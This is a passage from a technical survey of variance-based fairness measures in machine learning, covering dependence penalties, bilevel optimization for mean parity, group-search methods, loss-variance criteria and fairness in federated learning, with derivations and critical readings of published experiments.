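One could avoid the grid by averaging |m̂(s) − μ̂| over the people in the data instead. But smoothing in many dimensions also needs far more data. With k attributes, the error usually shrinks as N^(−4/(4 + k)), so with ten attributes, reducing it tenfold takes about 3,000 times as much data.

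### Penalties on dependence

Other methods penalize some measure of dependence between the predictions and S, which avoids estimating m(s). Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In its linear form, it is the sum of the squared covariances between the prediction and each sensitive variable:

HSIC = Σ Cov(g, Sⱼ)²

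For a linear model with centred variables, the best coefficients then have a closed form:

b = (XᵀX + λI + (γ/n²)·XᵀSSᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where n is the number of records, λ is an ordinary ridge penalty and γ sets the weight on fairness. The formula handles any number of sensitive variables.

If S consists of group indicators, the covariance with the indicator for group s is p(s)·(m(s) − μ), so

HSIC = Σ p(s)²·(m(s) − μ)²

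This is V with the group shares squared. A group with a 1 percent share has a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so HSIC also gives small groups too little weight.

For continuous attributes, the linear form measures only straight-line dependence. Pérez-Suay and colleagues therefore also give a version with a kernel κ on S. If S and S′ belong to two people picked at random, it equals

HSIC = E[(m(S) − μ)·(m(S′) − μ)·κ(S, S′)]

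The predictions enter this formula only through m. With a suitable kernel, such as the common Gaussian one, this HSIC is zero exactly when m is constant. The penalty therefore targets mean parity, although the paper describes its goal as full independence. In a simulated example, the penalized kernel regression matched the HSIC of a kernel regression without S and had about 30 percent lower error.

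The drawback of the kernel version is that it compares every pair of records, so 66,666 records require a table of about 4.4 billion entries. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) shows that an HSIC penalty is equivalent to a change in the prior of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for unknown functions. This gives a principled way to choose the model's settings.

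Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict S from the main network's predictions, and penalizes the main network when the adversary is accurate. If the adversary minimizes squared error, its optimal output is E[S|g], the average attribute among people with a given prediction. Mean parity instead requires E[g|S], the average prediction among people with a given attribute, to be constant. Suppose equal numbers of people are aged 20, 45 and 70, and their predictions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The average age is 45 at either prediction, so the adversary outputs 45 for everyone and does not detect that the average prediction differs by age.

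Jiang and colleagues prove that an optimal adversary's success, defined as one minus its average absolute error, is at least as large as GDP. This bound is trivial, though they see it as a link between the two methods. If S lies between 0 and 1, an adversary that always guesses 0.5 has a success of at least 0.5, and GDP cannot exceed 0.5. Lowering the adversary's success therefore guarantees nothing about GDP.

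The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) coefficient is the highest correlation that any function of S can have with any function of the prediction. It is zero only when S and the prediction are fully independent. If one transforms only S, the square of the highest correlation is V/Var(g), the first-order Sobol' index. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that there is no known accurate way to estimate HGR for continuous attributes.

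Another option is to change the features before training. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, repeatedly find the direction in a kernel space that best predicts S and remove it from the data. Any kernel method can then use the result. This approach does not optimize a particular fairness measure, so the user chooses the number of rounds by checking the measure of interest.

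### An inner regression for the conditional mean

Petrulionyte and colleagues return to V itself, under the name DPVar, and minimize

F = E[(g(X) − Y)²] + α·V(g)

The predictor is a neural network that uses only X, so S is needed for training but not for new people. A second network, h, estimates the average prediction at each value of S. For any function h,

E[(g − h(S))²] = E[(g − m(S))²] + E[(m(S) − h(S))²]

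The first term on the right does not depend on h, and the second is zero only if h equals m. The conditional mean therefore solves an ordinary regression of the predictions on S. Like kernel smoothing, this regression uses information from similar people, but the network learns from the data which differences in S matter.

The result is a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another. The inner problem fits h to the current predictions, and the outer problem adjusts the predictor. This is hard to optimize because changing the predictor also changes the best h. Replacing V with Var(h(S)) and holding h fixed would give a derivative of zero, because the predictor's weights do not appear in that expression.

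The correct derivative is surprisingly simple. Let ∂ denote the derivative with respect to one of the predictor's weights. Since V = E[(m(S) − μ)²],

∂V = 2·E[(m(S) − μ)·(∂m(S) − ∂μ)]

The term with ∂μ vanishes because m(S) − μ averages to zero. The derivative of a conditional average is the conditional average of the derivative, so ∂m(S) = E[∂g|S]. Substituting this and averaging over S gives

∂V = 2·E[(m(S) − μ)·∂g]

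and for the whole objective

∂F = 2·E[(g − Y)·∂g] + 2α·E[(m(S) − μ)·∂g]

The two terms combine into the gradient of an ordinary squared-error loss, with each person's outcome Y replaced by Y − α·(m(S) − μ). For example, if α = 2 and the average prediction for people with a certain demographic profile is 0.1 above the overall average, training lowers their target outcomes by 0.2. The targets shift whenever the predictions change.

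The paper derives the same formula through functional bilevel optimization. General bilevel methods have to invert a matrix of second derivatives with respect to the inner network's weights, which may be impossible if the network has more weights than necessary. If h is treated as a function instead of a list of weights, the second derivative of the squared error is 2, so the inversion becomes a division by 2.

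### Two solvers

The closed-form solver, FBO (functional bilevel optimization), uses this gradient directly. It divides the training data into two samples and repeats three steps:

1. Update h for several steps by regressing the current predictions on S in the first sample.
2. Calculate the fairness part of the gradient on the first sample and the accuracy part on the second, holding h fixed.
3. Change the predictor's weights accordingly.

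FBO depends on a good fit of h. If h is flexible enough to reproduce every prediction in the first sample, then h(S) equals g, and the fairness part of the gradient becomes the gradient of α·Var(g). The penalty then pulls all predictions towards the overall average, which also shrinks differences between people with the same S. This risk grows with the number of sensitive attributes.

The unrolled solver, ITD (iterative differentiation), takes K further training steps for h, calculates the variance of h(S) on the second sample and differentiates through all K steps instead of using the formula. This captures how h responds to a change in the predictor, but only over those steps. If each step closed a tenth of the remaining distance to the best h, five steps would capture 41 percent of the response. A larger K captures more but takes more time and memory.

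### A test with a known answer

On real data nobody knows the true conditional mean, so the researchers built a simulation in which V has an exact formula. S has three coordinates. The first two together determine two independent random variables, U and W, and the third is irrelevant. The features and the outcome are

X₁ = q(W) + noise
X₂ = (1 + U/2)·Z
Y = q(W) + 2·X₂ + noise

Here q is a wave-shaped function with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with W, and Z is random with mean zero. S changes the average of X₁ but affects only the spread of X₂. Mean parity should therefore restrict the use of X₁ but not X₂.

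For a linear predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, the conditional mean is b₁·q(W), so V = b₁². With the noise levels in the simulation, the squared error is

(b₁ − 1)² + 0.0225·b₁² + 1.25·(b₂ − 2)² + 0.01

and the penalized objective is smallest at b₁ = 1/(1.0225 + α) and b₂ = 2. The penalty thus shrinks only the first coefficient:

| Linear predictor | b₁ | b₂ | V | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.98 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
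| α = 1 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| α = 9 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Mean parity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Full independence of S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.01 |

A linear predictor that is fully independent of S must ignore both features, so its error is six times as large as under mean parity.

Each method trained 17 models with different penalties on each of ten simulated datasets. FBO followed the exact trade-off over almost the whole range of V. ITD moved in the same direction but covered a shorter range with the same number of updates, perhaps because its gradient includes only part of h's response.

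The other methods did not follow the exact trade-off, and the design explains most of these failures. Because q(W) is uncorrelated with every coordinate of S, there is nothing to reduce for the linear HSIC penalty or for a penalty on R², the share of variance that a linear regression on S explains.

GDP*, the version of GDP in this comparison, first reduces S to its two principal components, the directions in which S varies most. In this simulation, those are U and the irrelevant third coordinate, so the reduction discards W, the only variable that affects the average prediction. The experiment confirms that FBO works as the theory predicts, but it is a poor guide to how the methods compare on ordinary data.

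### Twenty-one datasets

For a broader test, Petrulionyte and colleagues started from 105 public regression tasks. In each, they chose 3 to 20 continuous features to serve as S and removed them from X. They preferred features that were correlated with both the outcome and other features, so that deleting them would not remove their influence. They kept a task only if it met three conditions:

- A reference model using X explained at least 10 percent of the variance in the outcome.
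- S explained at least 10 percent of the variance in that model's predictions.
- Removing the part explained by S raised the squared error by at least 2 percent of the outcome's variance.

Each of the 21 remaining tasks was run with 11 random seeds, for a total of 231 runs. The three budgets for V were 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest value that any method reached on validation data. The method with the lowest test error among those that met the budget won the run.

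ITD won most often at all three budgets. FBO came second at the tight and loose budgets, while GDP* narrowly beat it at the middle one. Both bilevel methods achieved these results with only half of the training outcomes, because they used the other half of the data to fit h.

A win rate doesn't measure the size of a win, and models had to meet the budget only on the validation data. The comparison with HSIC is also uneven, because its closed-form version is a linear model, whereas the other methods trained neural networks. HSIC may therefore have lost some comparisons for reasons unrelated to fairness.

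### Communities and Crime

The main test on real demographic data used the 1,994 US communities in the Communities and Crime dataset. The sensitive attribute S consisted of ten variables: four shares by race or ethnicity, four by age, the share of foreign-born residents and the share with limited English. The model predicted the violent crime rate from 72 other variables. Each of five random splits had 1,200 communities for training, 397 for validation and 397 for testing.

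FBO, ITD and HSIC had the lowest errors over most of the range of V. The R² penalty reached the smallest V, but with a much larger error. GDP* did well when the constraint was loose but never reached the lowest values of V. Its two components contained only 64 percent of the variance of S, which limited how much of the disparity it could remove.

A linear method from 2017 matched the new neural networks here and was much faster. The whole search for HSIC took 0.6 seconds, compared with training times of 9 seconds for FBO, 47 for ITD and 111 for GDP*. A plausible reason the linear method did so well is that average predictions change roughly linearly with the demographic shares, in which case the linear penalty misses little.

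The paper also compares the bilevel methods with GDP* on squared error plus w·V, with models chosen on the validation data for each weight w. Negative numbers favour the bilevel method:

| Weight w | FBO minus GDP* | FBO better in | ITD minus GDP* | ITD better in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.010 | 2 of 5 splits | +0.011 | 1 of 5 splits |
| 0.5 | −0.036 | 4 of 5 | −0.023 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | −0.143 | 5 of 5 | −0.124 | 5 of 5 |
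| 10 | −0.025 | 4 of 5 | +0.641 | 0 of 5 |

At w = 2, FBO reduced error by 0.020 and V by 0.062. ITD's poor result at w = 10 may come from the range of penalties, since the largest one available was selected in all five splits. The splits reuse the same communities, and even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625 in a sign test, so the researchers treat the results as a consistent pattern rather than a confirmed difference.

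They state several other limits. A low V should not be treated as equivalent to full demographic parity or as proof of fairness in general. Both training and evaluation rely on an estimate of the conditional mean, which is harder to obtain when S has more dimensions. The sensitive attributes in the 21-dataset benchmark are artificial. The Communities and Crime dataset describes places and reported crimes, so it does not support conclusions about how a model treats individuals.

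### Choosing the form of dependence in advance

A user who knows which forms of dependence matter does not need a flexible estimate of m. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, ask the user to choose a few functions of S, such as S, S² and S³. Their index, GeDI, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the predictions on these functions.

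With S alone, the index is the slope of the regression line:

GeDI = |Cov(S, g) / Var(S)|

If S is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, this slope equals the gap d between the group averages. Unlike V, the slope does not shrink when one group is small.

The index was designed as an alternative to HGR, which has a serious problem in finite samples. If every person has a different value of S, some function of S reproduces the predictions exactly, so the estimated HGR is 1 even if S and the predictions are unrelated. The index avoids this by allowing only a short list of functions of S. This also makes the result easy to interpret, because each coefficient belongs to a function with a known shape.

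The sum of coefficients is harder to interpret when it includes higher powers of S. In the earlier example, the average predictions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 at ages 20, 45 and 70. With S alone, GeDI is zero. With S and S², it is 0.029 if age is measured from birth but 0.00032 if measured from 45. The predictions are the same, so a limit on GeDI means little until the user fixes the units and zero point of S.

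Users can also limit each coefficient separately. They might allow a small linear effect of age, for example, and forbid all higher powers. Giuliani and colleagues tested this strict version and a limit on the total on Communities and Crime, with the share of Black residents as S and powers up to the fifth. The results for random forests, with GeDI as a multiple of its value in the original data, were:

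| Constraint | R² on new data | GeDI on training data | GeDI on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.70 | 2.03 |
| Limit on the total | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Limit on each coefficient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The constraints were much less effective on new data than on the training data, and they reduced accuracy considerably. With a two-valued race attribute and a single coefficient, GeDI rose only from 0.24 on the training data to 0.28 on new data, and R² was 0.52. Extra powers therefore make the constraints generalize less well, even when S is a single variable.

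### Searching for the groups that reveal the most

Regulators and auditors often want a list of groups even when the attribute is continuous. Standard categories can hide a disparity, since merging people with different average predictions lowers V. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* therefore looks for the division into K groups with the highest between-group variance. This variance cannot exceed V for the original continuous attribute, so maximizing it hides as little of the disparity as K groups allow.

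The method, FairGroups, cuts the range of S into M small intervals. It calculates the rate of yes decisions for every run of neighbouring intervals and then tries every way to divide the range into K groups. With 100 intervals and six groups, there are about 72 million combinations. For a single attribute, a standard dynamic program could find the same optimum in roughly K·M² = 60,000 steps, because the variance is a sum over groups.

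A faster alternative is to run K-means clustering on the rates in the small intervals. This method ignores how many people are in each interval, and it guarantees that each cluster covers an unbroken range of S only if the rate always rises or always falls with S.

The main experiment concerned skin tone in 84,602 photos of women from CelebA, a public set of celebrity faces. A neural network predicted whether human annotators had labelled each person "attractive". The researchers chose this label as an illustration because it is known to be biased. They used a numerical measure of skin colour and compared their groups with standard categories:

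| Division | Standard categories | K-means | FairGroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness, two groups | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.079 |
| Skin-tone angle, six groups | 0.078 | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| Lightness and hue, four groups | 0.054 | – | 0.084 |

The paper labels these figures as variances, but they may be standard deviations. A variance of 0.045 between two groups implies a gap of at least 42 percentage points, yet the text describes both standard lightness groups as close to the average. The ranking of the divisions is the same either way.

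A search for the largest disparity can also pick up chance differences, but that does not seem to have happened here. On 26,906 photos from another collection, the measure was 0.090 for the six groups from CelebA, close to the 0.093 for groups fitted to the new photos. Using FairGroups to divide lightness again, based on the annotators' labels instead of the predictions, showed that the network amplified the bias in the labels for the darkest skin tones.

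Correcting the predictions also worked better with FairGroups than with the six standard categories. The researchers moved the groups' score distributions closer together and measured the remaining dependence on skin tone with HGR. HGR fell from 0.126 to 0.095 with the standard categories and to 0.039 with FairGroups. Accuracy fell from 79.3 percent to 78.2 percent with the standard categories and to 78.1 percent with FairGroups.

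This correction requires a skin-tone measurement for each new person. FairGroups also handles at most two attributes, and the user has to choose the number of groups. It would first have to reduce the ten demographic variables in Communities and Crime to two, as GDP* does.

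## Variance of average losses across groups

Most of the measures so far compare a model's predictions across groups but ignore whether those predictions are right. A lender can therefore satisfy them by approving reliable borrowers in one group and random applicants in another. The variance of the groups' average losses instead measures how evenly the model performs across groups.

Let ℓ be the loss on one person. It may be the squared error, a 1 for a wrong decision and a 0 for a right one, or the log loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. The group loss is L(s) = E[ℓ | S = s], and the between-group variance of losses is

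Var(E[ℓ|S]) = Σ p(s)·(L(s) − E[ℓ])²

If the loss is the prediction itself (ℓ = g), the variance of average losses is V(g). The bounds for V(g) hold for any quantity that has an average in each group, so they also apply to losses, and they are again weakest for small groups.

### Equal predictions or equal losses

A perfect predictor outputs the true outcome for everyone. Its loss is zero in every group, but its average prediction for a group is that group's average outcome, so V(g) = Var(E[Y|S]). A constant predictor has V(g) = 0 but usually a higher loss in some groups than in others. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 80 percent of A and 60 percent of B would repay a loan:

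| Lending rule | Approval rate, A / B | Error rate, A / B | SD of approval rates | SD of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 80% / 60% | 0% / 0% | 10 points | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 100% / 100% | 20% / 40% | 0 | 10 points |
| Approve 70% of each group, repayers first | 70% / 70% | 10% / 10% | 0 | 0 |

The third rule meets both criteria, but only a lender who knew who would repay could apply it. Its errors in group A are all refusals of people who would have repaid, while its errors in group B are all loans to people who default.

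A model can also meet both criteria and be useless. If it predicts a 0.5 probability of repayment for everyone, the squared error is 0.25 for each person, whatever the outcome. A low variance of losses is therefore worth little unless the average loss is also low.

Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, combine the two. They begin with the strict requirement that the loss have the same distribution in every group, then weaken it to equal averages, E[ℓ|S] = E[ℓ]. The left side is a random quantity, because it depends on the group, and the right side is a constant. The two can agree for every group only if Var(E[ℓ|S]) = 0, which they relax to Var(E[ℓ|S]) ≤ ε. For training, they write down the objective

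E[ℓ] + √Var(E[ℓ|S])

With two groups of equal size, the mean plus the standard deviation equals the larger group loss. If the losses are a and b, the mean is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2, which add up to max(a, b). This doesn't hold for unequal groups, where the objective falls as the minority's loss rises if the majority has the higher loss. Holland and Tanabe are concerned about computation, since a variance term can make a convex problem nonconvex. They point to alternatives such as CVaR, the average loss of the worst-off share of the population.

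### Why group losses differ

A shift in the scores can close a gap between average predictions, but a gap between losses may have no such remedy. For squared error, with f* again the best predictor,

L(s) = E[Var(Y|X,S) | S = s] + E[(g − f*)² | S = s]

The first term is the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict in group s, and the second is how far the model departs from f*. Only better features can reduce the first term. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups, so a lender's errors could be larger for those groups even with the best model the data allow.

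The second term causes a trade-off when the same model is used for everybody. Fallah and colleagues study a single linear model for two groups in which the features relate differently to the outcome. Each group has its own best coefficients, and moving the model towards one group's coefficients usually raises the other group's error. The designer chooses a compromise by weighting each group's error. Estimation from limited data can then raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the fitted model may depart from the intended compromise even if the weighted error barely rises.

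### Every possible group at once

An institution may not know which groups to protect, or may not have recorded them. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, therefore consider every group that anyone could define from a person's features and outcome. For a group G with weight w(G) between 0 and 1, they define

MWLD(w) = max over G of w(G) · |E[ℓ | G] − E[ℓ]|

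The weights determine the kind of fairness. A weight of 1 for a few named groups and 0 for all others gives ordinary group fairness. A weight of 1 for every group above a minimum size protects all large groups, named or not.

A weight of 1 for every group, however small, would give the strongest protection, but Khani and colleagues prove that nobody can estimate the resulting measure from data. Suppose every group's average loss in a population is within 0.4 of the overall average. A second population is identical except that one person in 10,000 is replaced, with half of the replacements having a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1. The second population's overall average is at least 0.5 away from the loss of one of these two groups, so its maximum discrepancy is at least 0.5. But a sample of 1,000 people from it contains no replacements about 90 percent of the time, and then it looks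 just like a sample from the first population. The same argument works for larger samples if the replacements are rarer.

The remedy is to give smaller groups less weight. Khani and colleagues use w = pᵏ, where p is the group's share of the population and k is between 0 and 1. Searching over all groups only requires sorting everyone by loss and checking each place where the list could be cut in two. This works because, among groups of a given size, the one with the highest average loss consists of the people with the highest individual losses. Checking every group separately would be infeasible, since even 100 people form more than 10³⁰ groups.

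A smaller k gives small groups more protection but needs more data. In the theorem, the required sample grows as 1/(error)^(2 + 2/k), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data for k = 1 and 64 times as much for k = 1/2. On all the datasets tested, the difference between training and test values was also larger for smaller k.

### The link to the variance of individual losses

The choice k = 1/2 connects this measure to variance. For losses between 0 and 1,

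MWLD ≤ √Var(ℓ) ≤ MWLD · √(2 − 4·ln MWLD)

where Var(ℓ) is the variance of individual losses. If MWLD is 0.1, for example, the standard deviation of individual losses is between 0.1 and 0.33.

The left inequality comes from the law of total variance. Divide the population into G and everyone else, and let δ be the distance between G's average loss and the overall average. The variance between these two parts is p·δ²/(1 − p), which cannot exceed Var(ℓ), so √p·δ ≤ √Var(ℓ) for every group.

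For the right inequality, let P(u) be the share of people whose loss is at least u above the average. Their average excess is at least u, so √P(u)·u ≤ MWLD, and therefore P(u) ≤ MWLD²/u². This limits how many people can have very high losses, and the same argument limits how many can have very low ones. Adding up the squared deviations these limits allow gives the upper bound.

The bound also applies when the population changes. If a group's share grows from p to √p, the average loss rises by at most MWLD. For example, if individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a group grows from 4 to 20 percent of a lender's applicants, the average loss rises by at most 0.1.

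Protecting every possible group is a demanding goal. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 20 percent of people. The individual errors then have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the bound allows a group with a 20 percent share to have an error rate 80 points above the average. The people the classifier got wrong form such a group. Few people would call this discrimination, because the group's members have nothing else in common.

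### Coarse loss variance and the true label

If the sensitive attributes S are known, Khani and colleagues recommend averaging the losses of people with the same attributes, then taking the variance of those averages. They call this variance, Var(E[ℓ|S]), coarse loss variance. The same two-sided bound applies to it, with the maximum taken only over groups that S defines.

In one example, people vary in colour, height and whether they wear a hat. Everyone with a hat has a loss of 1, and the average loss is 0.5. If colour and height are the sensitive attributes and every combination of them has the same average loss, the coarse loss variance is zero, although the individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5.

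Each value of S is one combination of the attributes, so the measure also protects groups defined by several attributes at once. The Adult data have five categories of race, three of age and two of gender, which makes 30 combinations. Merging these in different ways gives more than a billion groups, such as people who are under 25 or are not white men. A cap on coarse loss variance limits the average loss of each of these groups, though more loosely for small groups.

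Coarse loss variance can still miss opposite mistakes, as in the third lending rule above. A logistic regression on the Adult data showed this pattern. It tended to predict high incomes for men and white people even when their incomes were low, and low incomes for women and Black people even when their incomes were high. When the two kinds of mistake have different consequences, as when a lender refuses a reliable applicant or approves a defaulter, Khani and colleagues compare only people with the same true outcome:

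E[Var(E[ℓ | S, Y] | Y)]

For the third lending rule, the variance is 0.0068, or a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The rule refuses 12.5 percent of repayers in group A and none in group B, and it approves 25 percent of defaulters in group B and none in group A. For yes/no decisions and error rates, this variance has the same formula as the one Bénesse and colleagues match to equalized odds, because once Y is fixed, a person's loss is either the decision or one minus the decision.

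### The cost of halving the variance

Khani and colleagues tested both variances as penalties for logistic regression, with log loss and with the outcome held fixed as above:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Sensitive attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High or low crime rate | Shares of Black, white, Asian and Hispanic residents, each above or below 20% | 16 |
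| Adult | 48,842 | High or low income | Race, age, gender | 30 |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit rating | Age, gender | 6 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Reoffending within two years | Race, age, gender | 30 |

Halving the variance of individual losses raised the average loss by 2 to 3 percent. Halving the coarse loss variance raised it by 1 to 2 percent, which makes sense because this penalty does not apply to differences within groups.

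On the German credit and crime data, a small penalty on individual losses lowered both the average loss and the variance on new data. Statisticians had already used this penalty to reduce overfitting, which is a risk with these two datasets because they have few records for their number of features. On the German data, the individual penalty also substantially reduced the coarse loss variance on new records, but the penalty aimed directly at coarse loss variance did not. The estimated group averages may have been too noisy to guide training, since there were six combinations and only 1,000 records.

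They also compared the coarse penalty with two earlier methods on COMPAS data, with race as the only sensitive attribute:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Zafar and colleagues | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Hardt and colleagues | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Coarse loss variance, moderate penalty | 66.1% | 2 points | 10 points |
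| Coarse loss variance, strong penalty | 65.6% | 4 points | 4 points |

The moderate penalty is practically equivalent to the method of Zafar and colleagues. The strong penalty has a much smaller gap in false negative rates than that method and is more accurate than the method of Hardt and colleagues. However, its gap in false positive rates is slightly larger than that of either method.

### Fairness without recorded groups

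Later work turned the variance of individual losses into a method for cases where nobody has recorded S. For any attribute, recorded or not,

Var(ℓ) = E[Var(ℓ|S)] + Var(E[ℓ|S])

The left side, Var(ℓ), does not depend on S. Neither term on the right can be negative, so Var(ℓ) is an upper bound on the between-group variance for every possible division of the population.

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit in a method called VFair. "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, here means that groups should be served about equally well, and "harmless" means that the average loss must not rise. VFair minimizes √Var(ℓ) among models whose average loss is as low as possible. This requirement excludes the useless model that predicts 0.5 for everyone.

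Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, had already reversed the usual constraint in this way for known groups. They search for the smallest disparity among models whose average loss stays below a limit, which can be set, for example, slightly above the loss of the model already in use. A bank may find it easier to state how much accuracy it is willing to lose than how large a disparity is acceptable. The search also helps auditors, because a company can hardly defend its current model as a business necessity if an equally good model has a smaller disparity. In an audit of the COMPAS risk scores, Coston and colleagues found that COMPAS had a larger disparity between Black and white defendants than any model in the set with comparable average loss.

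VFair enforces its limit during training by adjusting a weight λ at every step. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the losses. The combined update for both goals gives person i the weight

λ + (ℓᵢ − μ)/σ

so people with high losses count more. Without λ, everyone with a below-average loss would have a negative weight, and training would make their predictions worse. VFair sets λ to at least μ/σ, which keeps all weights at zero or above. It also raises λ whenever the variance term would otherwise slow the reduction of the average loss.

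Wang and colleagues compared VFair with ordinary training. They used the sensitive attributes only for evaluation, to calculate the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for VFair:

| Dataset | Overall performance | Gap between groups | Variance of individual losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Squared error* | | | |
| Law school | 0.129 → 0.130 | 0.073 → 0.066 | 0.049 → 0.037 |
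| COMPAS | 0.231 → 0.232 | 0.025 → 0.009 | 0.032 → 0.005 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.412 → 0.412 | 1.066 → 1.045 | 0.875 → 0.674 |
| AgeDB (age from photos) | 0.043 → 0.036 | 0.0015 → 0.0012 | 0.006 → 0.002 |
| *Accuracy* | | | |
| Adult | 84.7% → 84.7% | 16.1 → 15.7 points | 0.339 → 0.082 |
| Law school | 85.6% → 85.4% | 12.1 → 11.0 points | 0.370 → 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 66.7% → 66.8% | 7.2 → 6.3 points | 0.156 → 0.019 |
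| CelebA (face photos) | 92.8% → 93.4% | 3.6 → 2.7 points | 0.401 → 0.117 |

As promised, the method did not harm overall performance, but a large drop in the variance of individual losses often did little to narrow the gaps between groups. On the crime data, the variance fell by 23 percent and the gap by 2 percent. For classification, the variance fell by 71 to 88 percent, while the changes in the accuracy gap on Adult, law school and COMPAS were too small to distinguish from chance.

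This is because, by the law of total variance, the penalty acts on the sum of the within-group and between-group terms. When the within-group term is much larger, the optimizer can make most of its progress by reducing that term. In classification, the variance of individual errors also can't distinguish between classifiers with the same accuracy, because it equals e(1 − e) for any classifier with error rate e. VFair therefore uses the log loss instead, but a change in log loss affects accuracy only if it moves a prediction across the decision threshold.

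VFair may have narrowed the gap so much for squared error on COMPAS partly by moving predictions closer to 0.5, where everyone's loss is similar. Its average loss of 0.23 is not far below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would give.

Another experiment randomly split the test data into 4, 10 or 20 groups, 100 times each, and ranked three methods by the gaps in prediction error between groups. VFair almost always had the smallest gaps. This is weak evidence about real demographic groups, because random groups differ only by chance, and a lower variance of individual losses automatically makes such differences smaller. With 20 groups on COMPAS, VFair had the smallest gaps but usually the highest loss of the three methods for the worst-off group.

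The theoretical guarantee is also weak. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest gap between groups is at most √Var(ℓ) times a factor that grows with the number of records and is about 700,000 for a training set of 1,000. The bound from group shares is more useful, limiting the gap between two groups that each hold 10 percent of the records to 4.5 standard deviations. For VFair on COMPAS, that limit is 0.31, still more than 30 times the largest gap between the actual groups.

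### Devices as groups

In federated learning, many phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, improves the model on its own records, and a central server averages the results. The standard algorithm is FedAvg. Clients' data differ, so a model with good average accuracy can work badly for some of them. Here the clients take the place of demographic groups, and the usual fairness score is the variance of accuracy across them. By the convention described in the survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026), a model with lower variance counts as fairer.

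This convention was already in use in Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. They consider identical accuracy on every device unrealistic and aim for more uniform accuracy at about the same average. Their objective, q-FFL, raises each device's loss F to a power:

Σ pₖ·Fₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1)

where pₖ is the weight of device k. In training, this multiplies a device's usual influence by Fₖ^q. If q = 1, a device with twice the loss of another counts twice as much, and if q = 5, it counts 32 times as much. With q = 0 the objective is the ordinary average, and for very large q only the worst device matters. The multiplier is never negative, so the method never gains from raising a device's loss.

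| Dataset | q | Average accuracy | Worst 10% of devices | Variance across devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 291 → 48 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare text | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 82 → 54 |

The variances are in squared percentage points, so the standard deviation on the vehicle data fell from 17 points to 7. Li and colleagues report an average reduction in variance of 45 percent, but the vehicle data account for much of this, and the other reductions were between 27 and 35 percent. The Shakespeare result is also doubtful evidence for the objective, because with q = 0.001, doubling a device's loss raises its influence by only 0.07 percent, and the variances were uncertain by about half their size.

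### Comparison with each client's own best model

Some clients have harder data than others. Suppose one hospital has old scanners and cannot get its loss below 0.30, while another could reach 0.10. Equal losses would then require a loss of at least 0.30 at both. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) proves the general result that if the variance of client losses is zero, no client's loss can be lower than the best the client with the hardest data could achieve.

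One proposal replaces the variance of the clients' losses with the variance of their loss gaps, requiring Var(r) ≤ ε. The loss gap rₖ is the shared model's loss on client k minus the lowest loss that client could achieve with a model trained on its own data. For example, if the shared model's losses on two clients are 0.35 and 0.15, and the lowest losses they could achieve on their own are 0.30 and 0.10, both gaps are 0.05 and the model is perfectly fair by this criterion. A negative gap means that the client does better with the shared model than on its own.

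Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds a penalty on the variance of the gaps to the average loss, with a strength λ. Clients with above-average gaps get more weight in the next round of training. Selected results for handwritten characters (EMNIST, ten clients) and for digits of varying legibility (DirtyMNIST, five clients) were:

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Variance of gaps |
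|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, FedAvg | 69.2% | 0.106 | −0.459 | 0.033 |
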